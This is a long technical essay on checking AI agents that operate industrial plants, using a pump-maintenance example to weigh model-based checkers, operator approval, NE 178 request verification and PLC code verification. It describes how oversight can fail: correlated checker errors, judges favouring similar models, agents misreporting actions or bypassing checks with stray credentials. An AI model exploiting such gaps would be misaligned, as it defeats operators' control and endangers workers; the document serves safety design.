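Language models' mistakes overlap a great deal, which limits how many of one model's errors a second model can catch. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second would catch most of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest published comparison, used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first set and 60 per cent on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13 per cent and 33 per cent of the time.

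Buying the two models from different companies helps only slightly. After allowing for the models' accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the first set and 2.2 on the second. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although no public statement links the two. More accurate models also had more errors in common.

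These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the probability that a checker misses an error. Suppose the agent gets 100 questions wrong and the checker, answering them itself, gets 50 of those wrong too. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those 50, the checker will accept 30 of the agent's 100 errors. A checker that was right 90 per cent of the time, and whose errors were independent of the agent's, would get ten of the 100 questions wrong. If it chose at random among three wrong answers, it would match the agent on about three and accept those errors. Some of the measured agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which cause two correct models to be marked wrong.

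*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested models as checkers. Nine models judged whether the written answers of 39 models were right, without an answer key. The study measured the similarity of two models by taking how often they agreed, subtracting the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and dividing by the largest possible excess. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

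All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The effect remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between similarity and marks of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, one of the largest Qwen models judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent, so the judge had overestimated both and ranked them in the wrong order.

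Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies used models that are well out of date. If the trend has continued, the models of late 2026 make fewer errors but are more likely to share the ones they still make, which are the errors a plant needs its checker to catch.

The newer *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the effect of using the same model as the checker from other causes of missed errors. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six. The researchers hid which model had written each answer, started every judgement in a fresh conversation, and accounted for differences in how lenient each model was as a judge and how easy its errors were to accept. Even so, a model was consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself.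 A different model is therefore a better checker than a second copy of the same one, at least on this task.

Agents that write controller code raise the same question. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a way to test whether programs written by 12 models fail independently. According to the paper, reading the code is still the most reliable way to tell whether two failures have the same cause, because different faults can produce the same behaviour and similar faults can behave differently depending on the input. The programs were in general-purpose languages such as Python and C++, not PLC languages.

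A plant could measure the dependence between its agent and checker. According to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, the test must use the agent's own errors, because a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss those the agent tends to make. Suppose the checker misses 10 per cent of errors planted by engineers and 40 per cent of the agent's real ones. If the two sets are equally hard to spot, the checker automatically accepts (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or one in three, of the agent's errors, which is between the handbook's moderate and high levels of dependence. An agent that errs once in 100 actions would need about 10,000 actions to produce 100 errors, so the plant should collect them on a simulator.

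### Ranking the sources of independence

This table lists ways a second check can differ from the first, from most to least useful. The order is a judgement, because no study appears to have compared them all in one plant.

| What differs | Example at pump B | What the checks may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A camera or a person at the pump, instead of the tags the agent reads | Confusion about which pump is B |
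| Information | The permit register, which the agent has not seen | A mistake copied into both sets of records |
| Method | A fixed rule that refuses the start if any open permit names the pump | Wrong or missing data |
| Time | A second look just before the start | The same misunderstanding |
| Model | Another company's model reading the same tags | The data and many errors of reasoning |

A different sensor comes first because it can show that the data is wrong, but it has to measure something relevant. A second flow meter on pump A would confirm that the flow was falling but show nothing about the fitter. The permit register would be more useful for that.

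Swain and Guttmann use a tax return to show why the information and method used in a second check matter. An accountant who works only from the client's figures depends on them completely and will not notice a believable mistake in them. When the client checks his own arithmetic, dependence between the two additions is high if he adds the column in the same direction as before and low if he adds in the opposite direction, although he may still misread the same untidy 3 as an 8.

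They also suggest waiting a day. By then the client has forgotten his sums, so the second calculation is essentially independent of the first. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again. With a language model, starting a new conversation immediately removes the first calculation from its context, but the same misreading may recur. Waiting is more useful for finding changes in the plant, such as the fitter's return to pump B.

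Using a different model as the second check ranks last because the measured overlap in errors between models is large and because the second model usually gets the same data as the first. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) treats the choice of model as only one of four kinds of independence. The reviewer should also have no access to the conversation that produced the work, no memory of earlier reviews of it, and no subordinate role that might make it defer to the first model.

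The same paper considers giving the reviewer only the finished work, without the original request, so that it has to judge the work on its merits. This may suit code, but it would be a mistake for the agent's command, because "start pump B" looks fine by itself. A plant that already pays for a second model could make it much more useful by withholding the agent's explanation and giving the model access to the permit register and a camera at the pump.

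## Approval by a human operator

For a second check, most plants will think first of a person in the control room. The agent proposes an action, and the command goes to the controller only after the operator approves it. Government agencies recommend this arrangement, but it protects the fitter at pump B only if the operator has the means and the time to learn something the agent doesn't know.

### Official advice

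Nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued the main official guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on 3 December 2025. It places AI agents and language models on business networks, where they might improve workflows. The agencies also prefer plants to send data out to an AI system rather than give it lasting access to the control network. An agent that can start pump B has more access than they envisage, although they do not rule it out. They advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also say language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions.

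The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The plant should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before that happens, and its safety and emergency procedures should explain how to bypass the AI. The plant should also log the AI's inputs and outputs, with timestamps, under an identity distinct from any person's or other machine's. An investigator could then tell whether the agent or the operator had changed a setpoint.

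The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," meaning the physical safety of people and property. That principle helps decide who is accountable for an accident, but it gives the operator no evidence about pump B.

The agencies state that following their guidance is voluntary. Later official documents add detail but are also guidance. The fullest is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five of the seven countries published on 1 May. It is mainly for IT systems and refers plant owners back to the December guidance, but it is stricter about agents than that guidance. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to prevent them from taking high-impact actions without human approval. It also recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions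 need approval. In a notice on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, predicts that compliance demands will grow, and cites the EU AI Act, China's new policy on agents and American work on standards.

### What goes into an approval

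Suppose the agent asks to start pump B, and the operator sees a short message that the flow from pump A is falling and pump B is available, with options to approve or reject the request. Everything in that message comes from the agent, which can misreport its own actions. The screen should therefore show the exact command that the pre-execution check is holding, not the agent's description of it. It should also list any open or suspended permits on pump B, taken directly from the permit system.

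The approval should cover that one command and expire within a minute or two. Otherwise the operator could give permission at 02:00 and the agent could use it at 02:20, after the fitter has gone back to the pump. The May guidance warns of a similar weakness in office software, where a program checks an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, and an attacker later exploits the outdated result.

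The operator needs sources of information besides the agent, such as a camera, a radio link to the fitter, or a colleague who can walk to the pump. Operators also learn a lot informally. The operator may have issued the fitter's permit that evening or heard her ask for a spare part over the radio. Such knowledge is independent of the agent, but a plant can't rely on it, because an operator who started at 22:00 may have none of it.

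Each check also takes time. If searching the permits and calling the fitter takes five minutes, an operator with no other duties can make 12 such checks an hour. If an agent sends a request every two minutes, the operator receives 30 an hour and will either fall behind or stop checking. The log of approvals will look much better if they stop checking, because it will show fast approvals and no backlog.

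Finally, someone has to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. Treating silence as consent defeats the purpose of asking for approval, because operators are most likely to miss a request when they are busy with an emergency. Treating it as refusal is usually better, provided the software also alerts somebody else. The May guidance likewise recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. For pump B, the worst likely result of a refusal is that the safety system shuts the reactor down. But refusal is a safe default only if the plant is safe without the action, and an engineer has to confirm this for each type of request.

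### Actions, ranges and stop buttons

Approving each action gives the operator the most control and the most work. It suits infrequent actions that could injure someone, such as starting a pump.

An operator can instead approve a range. For example, the operator might allow the agent to keep the cooling water anywhere between 24 and 28 °C until the end of the shift, with fixed software enforcing the limits. The operator thinks about the limits once, when no alarm is sounding, and the agent can then make any number of small adjustments within them. However, the operator has to consider how changes combine. Raising the reactor's feed by 10 per cent may be harmless, and so may cutting the cooling flow by 10 per cent, but doing both could overheat the reactor. A range also doesn't help with pump B, which is either on or off.

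With a stop button, the agent acts without asking for approval, and the operator watches and stops it if something goes wrong. This can work when harm develops slowly, as in the Korean test chamber, which took about an hour to warm up. It would not protect the fitter, because the shaft would already be turning by the time the operator pressed the button. The May guidance warns that agents can also work faster than people can monitor them.

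The design of a stop button must specify what happens when the operator presses it. If the button only cuts off the agent's commands, every valve and pump stays as it was at that moment. For example, if the agent has just stopped pump A and has not yet started pump B, the reactor is left with no cooling flow. The button should therefore hand control to the ordinary controller, with a tested procedure for getting from any half-finished sequence to a safe state.

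Some requests may not need an operator, because NE 178, a recommendation from the process-automation users' association NAMUR, allows software to accept them automatically.

### Twenty seconds or thirty minutes

Suppose pump A fails suddenly, and the safety system will shut the reactor down unless the cooling flow recovers within 20 seconds. In a second case, a strainer in front of pump A slowly clogs, and the flow will reach the shutdown limit in 30 minutes. The table gives invented but plausible times for each step of an approval.

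| Step | Sudden failure | Slow clogging |
|---|---|---|
| The agent detects the fault and writes its request | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| The operator notices the request and reads it | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| The operator searches the permits and calls the fitter | No time | 5 minutes |
| A colleague walks to pump B, checks it and reports back | No time | 12 minutes |
| Pump B starts and the flow recovers | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
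| Total | 20 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Time left over | None | 9 minutes |

In the sudden failure, the operator can read the message and press a button but cannot check anything. If the operator is looking at another screen when the message appears, the reactor shuts down anyway.

An ordinary controller should handle this fault, not an AI agent that needs approval. The controller can start a standby pump almost immediately, using a fixed rule that engineers have tested. A person can check hours earlier that pump B is clear before switching it to automatic. The plant then disables the automatic start whenever a permit opens on the pump. If pump A fails while the fitter is working on pump B, the shutdown is the right outcome.

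The slow fault leaves enough time for a proper check, and the visit to the pump takes most of that time. There are nine minutes to spare, so the software might alert a second person after four minutes without an answer. After nine minutes without an answer, there would no longer be time for a visit, and the plant should start reducing the reactor's output in an orderly way.

An agent could also give people more time by reducing the reactor's feed. This lowers the heat the reactor produces, which might extend the time available from 30 minutes to an hour, and doesn't move any part of pump B. The supervisor could approve a range for that action at the start of the shift. Earlier warning would also help. With five to ten minutes' notice before an alarm, which is Honeywell's figure, the operator would have time to search the permits and call the fitter, but not enough for the 12-minute visit.

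### Whether approval is verification

An approval shows that someone with authority accepted an action. Verification requires evidence that the action is safe, and an approval may not include any.

An operator who sees only the agent's summary and the sensor values the agent used cannot tell that the fitter is there, so even a careful operator would approve the start. For this error, the operator's check has close to complete dependence on the agent's judgment, in Swain and Guttmann's terms.

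The same operator might still catch other mistakes. Someone who has run the plant for 20 years would question a request to start the wrong pump or to cool a reactor that is already too cold. Experience is a separate source of information, even when the data is the same, so approval can catch implausible requests. It is less likely to catch a request that looks normal but relies on a false or missing fact.

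Giving the operator the final say does not solve this. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), which is mainly about decisions like those judges and doctors make, cites evidence that people over-rely on automated advice even when they keep formal authority. An operator in that position can take the blame for an accident they had no means to prevent.

A better design requires the operator to obtain information the agent lacks. The system could block approval until someone scans the code on pump B and reports that the guard is on and the area is clear. A tick box labelled "area clear" would encourage operators to sign without checking, as was common on Piper Alpha.

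### Experiments on over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated outputs too much and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how it leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag. An operator makes the first error by approving a bad request, and the second by no longer watching pump A because the agent has not mentioned it. No approval screen can prevent the second error, because there is no request to approve.

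Measured rates of following incorrect AI advice vary widely with the people and the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The experiment did not test what people miss when the system gives no advice.

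Professional operators may do better than most experimental subjects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether an offender would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three studies found bias under those same conditions, but their evidence for it was much weaker. However, an operator who handles 30 requests an hour on a night shift also has reasons to hurry.

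The December guidance recommends asking the agent to explain itself, but the experimental evidence for this remedy is discouraging. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

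Explanations from language models have not clearly done better. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI model, and some also received a language model's analysis. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy, or how often they followed the AI when it was wrong or overruled it when it was right. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of chat-based and graphical support in industrial tasks, cites earlier studies that link stronger over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. An operator may therefore check a command to start pump B less carefully if the agent justifies it in three fluent paragraphs than if it shows only the command.

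Control-room experiments are closer to the pump example but have mostly tested something else. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms, the second had prioritised alarms, the third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had those plus AI decision support. In the hardest scenario, the cooling water failed and alarms filled the screen. Only a field operator could repair the fault, so the participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

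In that scenario, people with prioritised alarms were significantly less likely than those with ordinary ones to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). Errors did not differ significantly in the two easier scenarios. Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. The result is therefore suggestive at best, though it fits what happened in the flood of alarms at Three Mile Island.

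In all three scenarios, the fault is in the plant rather than the advice, so they test whether the advice helps operators, not whether operators catch its mistakes. No published control-room experiment appears to have measured how often operators approve a wrong action proposed by a language-model agent.

Such an experiment would need an agent that is wrong as rarely as a real one, but researchers usually make errors common so that they can measure them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, simulated an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time, to produce enough errors to study without making participants distrust it. Someone who sees one bad recommendation in four stays alert, but an operator whose agent is wrong once in 100 requests may go weeks without a reminder that it makes mistakes.

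A plant can check its own records for over-reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy as one warning sign. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, later review shows that 20 were wrong, and the operators approved 995. They must have approved at least 15 wrong requests, because only 980 were correct. An acceptance rate equal to the system's accuracy does not rule out over-reliance, because operators who approve 980 requests may have approved all 20 wrong ones and rejected 20 correct ones.

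### The case for acting without approval

Plants already let machines act without human approval. A controller may adjust a valve thousands of times a day, and nobody would want to approve each adjustment. Requiring an operator to approve an agent's actions slows the agent, takes the operator's attention away from the plant and, if the operator approves nearly everything, creates a record of checks that nobody really made. Human intervention can also do harm, as when operators at Three Mile Island cut the flow of replacement water to the reactor.

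The West Point results strengthen this case, because people also reject good advice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent makes 980 correct requests and 20 wrong ones, and that the operators reject 5 per cent of the correct requests (49) and catch half of the wrong ones (10). Approval is then worthwhile only if a wrong action does, on average, at least 4.9 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected request. For small adjustments to a cooling-water temperature, where either mistake wastes a little energy, the plant would be better off without approval.

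For pump B, the same calculation favours requiring approval. A wrongly rejected start delays production by some days at most, but in a wrong start the fitter could lose her hands or her life. No plausible number of needless rejections would outweigh that. The calculation assumes that the operators catch half of the wrong requests. If they see only what the agent sees, they may catch none of the ones that matter, and approval would then delay production without preventing harm. That would be a reason to improve the check, but the agent should still not start the pump without one.

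An agent differs from an ordinary controller, which can move a valve without approval because engineers examined and tested its fixed rule before the plant started. Engineers can't examine every request a language-model agent might write, but they can examine the limits placed on the agent. It should be free to act without approval where fixed software enforces those limits, an engineer has shown that every combination of actions within them is safe, and nobody could be touching the equipment. In all other cases, the plant should require an operator's approval, and someone should have to obtain evidence from outside the agent as part of that step.

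### Keeping the ability to run the plant

A fallback works only if someone can still use it. The December guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, and the agencies expect human oversight to help keep operators in practice. Approving requests probably gives operators less practice than making the decisions. For example, an operator who reads "strainer clogging, start pump B" does not have to work out why the flow is falling.

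Many practitioners already doubt that their plants could manage without their control systems. In the 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey, which the cybersecurity training company SANS (2026) presented on 10 November, only 15 per cent of respondents said their critical operations were fully capable of running by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent answered "partially capable", and 40 per cent did not know. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS surveyed 696 practitioners and asked about safe production without centralised control.

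SANS also surveyed senior security executives, and every one who answered expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised the company's business IT. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not give the number of executives. Seven security vendors sponsored the research, and several sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. Even so, the 40 per cent who did not know are a bad sign, because respondents whose plant had tried running by hand would know.

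These figures do not show that AI has eroded anyone's skills, because the survey covered the loss of the whole control system, perhaps after a cyberattack, and did not compare plants with and without AI. They also cannot establish a trend. SANS found in its 2023 survey that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual running during a cyber incident, but having a plan does not mean an organisation could follow it for more than two days.

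Losing an AI agent is also a smaller problem than losing the control system. If the agent fails, the controllers still hold their setpoints and the screens still work, so operators need to diagnose faults and choose setpoints themselves but do not have to turn valves by hand. A plant should practise for both, because an attack that disables the agent could disable the controllers too.

The people who would do this work are often missing from the exercises. Zorz reports that the executives' organisations require IT security staff to attend 83 per cent of their exercises for cyberattacks on control systems, but require plant managers and front-line engineers and operators to attend only 58 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent of the practitioners said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. If those veterans retire after an agent has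 done the diagnosis for several years, their replacements may never have done it alone.

A plant could switch the agent off for one randomly chosen shift each month and have operators run the process with the ordinary controls. It could then compare how quickly they found faults with their times before the agent was installed, using a simulator for faults too rare or dangerous to wait for. If their times got worse, the plant would need to schedule more shifts without the agent, even though each would probably use a little more energy.

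## Software checks between the agent and the controller

An operator can properly review a few unusual requests in a shift, but not hundreds of small ones, and many of a plant's limits are simple enough for a program to enforce. With a pre-execution check, the agent has no write access to the controller. It sends each request to a separate, fixed program, which passes it on or blocks it. The same request and plant data always produce the same result, so engineers can test the program thoroughly before they connect the agent, which they cannot do with a language model.

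The safety layer in Joo and Kim's air-handling plant was a check of this kind, written for one experiment. NE 178, "Verification of Request", which NAMUR dates to 10 March 2025, describes a general design for the process industry.

### How NE 178 handles a request

NE 178 is part of a scheme for connecting new software to existing plants without disturbing their control systems. NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI's *MTP and NOA* (2021), a status report by industry bodies, describes a one-way channel that carries plant data out and a secured path that brings requests back in. Pakala and Diedrich's *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept* (2025) explains that the scheme at first gave outside software read-only access, and that NE 178 adds the ability to write. Checking these requests protects the plant only if there is no other way in. An agent that also has an engineer's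 password for the controller can bypass the check.

The table applies the steps of NE 178 to a request to start pump B.

| Step | Question | Example at pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Who is asking, and may they ask for this? | The agent's certificate is valid and its role covers the cooling pumps |
| Verification | Is the request complete and valid? | The request names a pump and gives a reason |
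| Mapping | Which values in the control system would change? | "Start pump B" becomes a start command to one particular motor |
| Propagation | None: the request waits in a queue | The start waits until the software has dealt with earlier requests |
| Acceptance | Is the plant ready for the change now? | The motor has no fault and no permit is open on the pump |
| Mapping verification | Are the new values plausible? | The requested speed is within the pump's limits |

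A request that fails any step goes no further. Valve World Expo's summary of NE 178 omits the queue, but Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) count it as one of six steps in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*. They built all six on a single industrial computer at RWTH Aachen University and worked out most of the details themselves, because NE 178 does not specify how to implement each step.

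Mapping is probably the most useful step for a language-model agent. In Zhao and colleagues' system, each request names a type of change, such as "motor speed configuration", and the software looks for that name in a list that engineers wrote. If the name is not there, the software refuses the request. Whatever the agent writes, only listed changes can reach the controller, and engineers can test every entry.

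The range check comes last because the agent may request a relative change. Suppose a stirrer has a limit of 800 revolutions per minute (rpm) and the agent asks for 30 per cent more speed. This would be allowed at 500 rpm, since the new speed would be 650 rpm, but at 700 rpm it would take the stirrer to 910 rpm, over the limit. The software must therefore read the current speed just before it acts.

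Zhao and colleagues store queued requests on disk so that a power cut does not erase them. That suits a recipe change, but a request to start pump B could survive the power cut and run an hour later, when the fitter has the guard off. Acceptance comes after the queue, so the software checks the plant again before it acts. Each request should still expire after a minute or two, which would be easy to add because requests already include their creation time.

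According to Valve World Expo, feedback under NE 178 is meant to tell the sender the status of a request without revealing how the plant works inside. An agent benefits from more detail. If it learns that an open permit caused a refusal, it can call an operator instead of trying again. The same detail would help an attacker probing the plant, so engineers have to choose which reasons the agent may see.

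Zhao and colleagues tested their system with eight cases. It set a stirrer to 700 rpm as requested and refused six faulty requests, including one from an operator without the necessary authority and one for a value outside the allowed range. In the remaining case, it correctly reported that its queue was empty. Staff sent the requests by hand, and the designers had planned for each fault. The tests therefore show that the steps work, but not how often a wrong request from an agent would get through. Zhao and colleagues write that industry has not yet fully implemented NE 178's mechanism, although ABB and Emerson offer proprietary versions.

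The design lets optimising software installed on the same computer as the checks skip authentication and authorisation, because only the system's manager can install it. This is reasonable for a learned optimiser with a fixed kind of output, but a language-model agent should go through every step, even if a trusted person installed it, because reading a misleading document can change its behaviour.

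### The water tank, with numbers

The clearest worked example comes from an earlier version of the 2025 paper, Pakala and Diedrich's *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, which relies on a published description of the draft NE 178. A pump fills a tank through valve 0041, and water drains through valve 0043. The ordinary controller keeps the level between a minimum and a maximum. It closes the inlet and opens the drain when the level is one unit below the maximum, and does the opposite when the level is one unit above the minimum.

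Outside software may only request that the inlet valve be opened or closed. If it requests closure because the water supply has to stop indefinitely, the check allows this only when the tank's water level is above the midpoint between the minimum and maximum, presumably so that the tank keeps a reserve.

Pakala and Diedrich give no figures, so this example assumes a minimum of 20 litres and a maximum of 80, which average 50. The software allows the request at 62 litres and refuses it at 41. The outcome at exactly 50 litres is unclear, because the stated rule requires a level above the average, but the software as described refuses only a level below it. Engineers can find gaps like this by testing a rule at its boundary.

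When the software accepts the request, it closes both valves. NE 178 requires it to refuse the whole request if any one of the changes is impossible. Suppose the drain valve is stuck open and lets out 2 litres a minute. If the software closed only the inlet, the level would fall from 62 to 21 litres in about 20 minutes. The ordinary controller would then reopen the inlet, although somebody had asked for the supply to stop. Refusing both changes leaves the plant as it was, and an operator can deal with the drain valve first.

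This rule helps only if the software has data showing that the valve is stuck. If the valve jams a second after the request passes, the equipment still carries out half of the request. Pakala and Diedrich assume that every value the software writes produces the matching change in the equipment, and their system then reports the request as "implemented". That report shows the commanded state, as the light at Three Mile Island did. In a real plant, the software should keep monitoring the level. With both valves closed, the level should stay at 62 litres, and a reading of 52 after five minutes would show that water was still draining.

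### Automatic acceptance and the official advice

Pakala and Diedrich write that NE 178 calls for efforts to automate acceptance and avoid human involvement. Taken literally, this recommendation conflicts with the December 2025 guidance's preference for a human in the loop when AI actively controls equipment.

Zhao and colleagues favour automatic checks because they relieve operators of routine work, reduce downtime and remove some chances for human error. A plant can follow both recommendations by making an operator's approval one more condition of the acceptance step. The software then enforces the approval, so an agent cannot use persuasion to get around it. For a small change in cooling-water temperature, the software would check only the state of the plant. For pump B, it would also check for an approval from the last two minutes and block the start if there was none.

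### Testing a recovery plan on a simulation

Checking a command against limits can show that it is allowed, but not that it will solve the problem. *From Detection to Action* adds a simulation of the plant to test commands before they are used. Monitoring software first detects and identifies a fault. One language-model agent then chooses a safe operating state, and another proposes commands to reach it. Ordinary software runs those commands on the simulated plant, with the fault present, and checks the result against operating limits and interlocks, which are rules that block an action unless certain conditions hold. If the plan fails, the agents receive the reason and try again. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a fixed fallback takes over.

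The researchers, from Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, tried this on two simulated plants with two small OpenAI models. The first plant mixed liquids from several tanks and had five possible faults, such as a blockage or a failed pump. Each model was tested ten times on each fault. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the plant in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The published totals, 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60, apparently include ten runs with no fault.) The second plant was a chemical reactor with three possible faults. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23.

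A run on the reactor counted as a failure if the agents used up their five retries and the fallback took over, even if the plant kept running. Most failures occurred when the cooling valve was stuck nearly shut. GPT-4.1-mini solved that problem in all ten runs, typically after about two corrections, but GPT-4o-mini solved it in only four.

GPT-4o-mini's errors on the mixing plant are more worrying for anyone working on a machine. It switched on every pump and valve it needed, but also some that should have stayed off. When the main pump had weakened, 71 of its 184 switch-on commands were unnecessary. An extra start in a simulation only means a retry, but in a plant it could turn a shaft while someone has their hands on it. The researchers suggest giving the agent only the equipment in the chosen plan, which would remove this kind of error before a check had to catch it.

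The agents took between 33 and 52 seconds on average, depending on the plant and the model. That is too slow for the sudden failure of pump A, which leaves 20 seconds to respond, but fast enough for the strainer that clogs over half an hour.

Nobody has tested this system on a real plant. It also depends on an accurate simulation, and a simulation covers only the faults engineers have modelled. In the experiments, the agents received the correct diagnosis. If the monitoring software had blamed a blocked pipe when the real cause was a leak, the simulation would have tested the recovery plan against the wrong fault and might have approved it.

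### Controller code is harder to check than a setpoint

A setpoint is a single number, so a program can check it against a limit. A range check cannot establish whether controller code is safe, because the code has to handle every situation the machine may encounter.

In an example from *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a program tells a gripper to close on a workpiece, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. Each command is allowed and the order is right. But if the gripper closes too slowly, the lift rises before the gripper has hold of the workpiece and leaves it behind. The program should wait for a signal that the gripper is holding something before it raises the lift.

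PLCWorld is a set of 100 programming tasks on simulated machines such as grippers, lifts and conveyors. Each task has several operating conditions, for example a faster or slower gripper, for a total of 473 cases. The simulated machine responds to the program's outputs, and its new state determines the next sensor readings. Kim and colleagues scored separately whether the machine finished its job and whether it broke a safety constraint on the way, for instance by moving without a required interlock.

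Six language models each wrote three programs for every task, without tools or a chance to revise. GPT-5.5 did best overall. It succeeded in 84 per cent of both the easy cases, which involve one basic function, and the medium ones, in which several functions serve one job. Its success rate fell to 25 per cent in the hard cases, in which separate jobs compete for the same equipment. On the hard tasks about moving and positioning machinery, 65 per cent of the runs of its programs broke a safety constraint.

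Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs completed the task in 758 runs, but broke a safety constraint in 71 of them, or nearly one in ten. An engineer who tested only for task completion would have missed these violations.

Kim and colleagues then tried four workflows that add checks and repairs to GPT-5.5: LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC. Several of them use a compiler, which translates the code into a form the controller can run and rejects syntax errors. Two use model checking, a mathematical search for violations of a stated rule.

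| Method | Main checks | Cases that succeeded | Runs that broke a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | None | 61% | 19% |
| LLM4PLC | Compiler, and model checking of the plan | 58% | 19% |
| Agents4PLC | Compiler, and model checking of the code | 53% | 18% |
| AutoPLC | Compiler and format checks | 63% | 16% |
| SemaPLC | Compiler and run-time checks | 55% | 19% |

None of the four workflows clearly beat GPT-5.5 alone, because the differences in success were within the margin of uncertainty. A program could also pass a workflow's own checks and still be unsafe. The programs for 89 of the tasks passed SemaPLC's checks, but they broke a safety constraint in 81 of 414 cases.

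The workflows tested were adapted versions with limits on time and cost, so the results do not show how well the originals perform. Kim and colleagues also have not compared their simulated machines with real ones. Newer models may well do better, and an engineer would normally revise a program several times before using it. The results are still strong evidence against letting an agent load its own code into a running plant just because it compiles.

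### What model checking proves

Model checking covers every situation that a mathematical model of the program allows, while testing covers only those that somebody thought of. The engineer states a property, such as "the output that starts pump B is never on while the maintenance block is on". The model checker then works out every state that any sequence of inputs could lead to from the program's initial state. It either finds a sequence that breaks the property, which the engineer can use to correct the code, or shows that none exists.

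Model checking gives much stronger evidence than a test, but the number of states grows quickly. A program with 20 internal on/off values can have about a million states (2²⁰). Adding one 16-bit timer multiplies that by 65,536, to about 69 billion. Model checkers can treat large groups of states together, but they still often run out of time. In Agents4PLC, which allowed 120 seconds to check each attempt, checking timed out on 69 of the 100 tasks.

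Agents4PLC fully verified its programs for 11 tasks. Those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and never broke a safety constraint, whereas programs whose verification timed out broke one in 85 of 354 cases. Model checking may not explain this difference, because simple programs are both easier to verify and more likely to be right. Even so, a plant could reasonably refuse any code whose verification had not finished.

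The three failures among the verified programs seem to come from a single program, which Kim and colleagues examine in detail. The machine had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor turned on once the receiver had the workpiece. The language model treated the sensor's signal as a sign that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for the signal before releasing the workpiece. Because the sensor could turn on only after the release, the machine stood still until the test ended.

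Model checking missed this error for two reasons. The AI model that wrote the code also wrote the properties and misread the sensor the same way in both, so the code satisfied the properties. The checker also had no model of the machine and allowed any sensor to turn on at any time, so it could not detect that this one never would.

That second assumption is cautious when checking that something must never happen. If pump B's start output stays off for every possible combination of inputs, it also stays off for the combinations that can occur in practice. But the assumption makes the checker nearly useless for showing that a machine will eventually finish its job.

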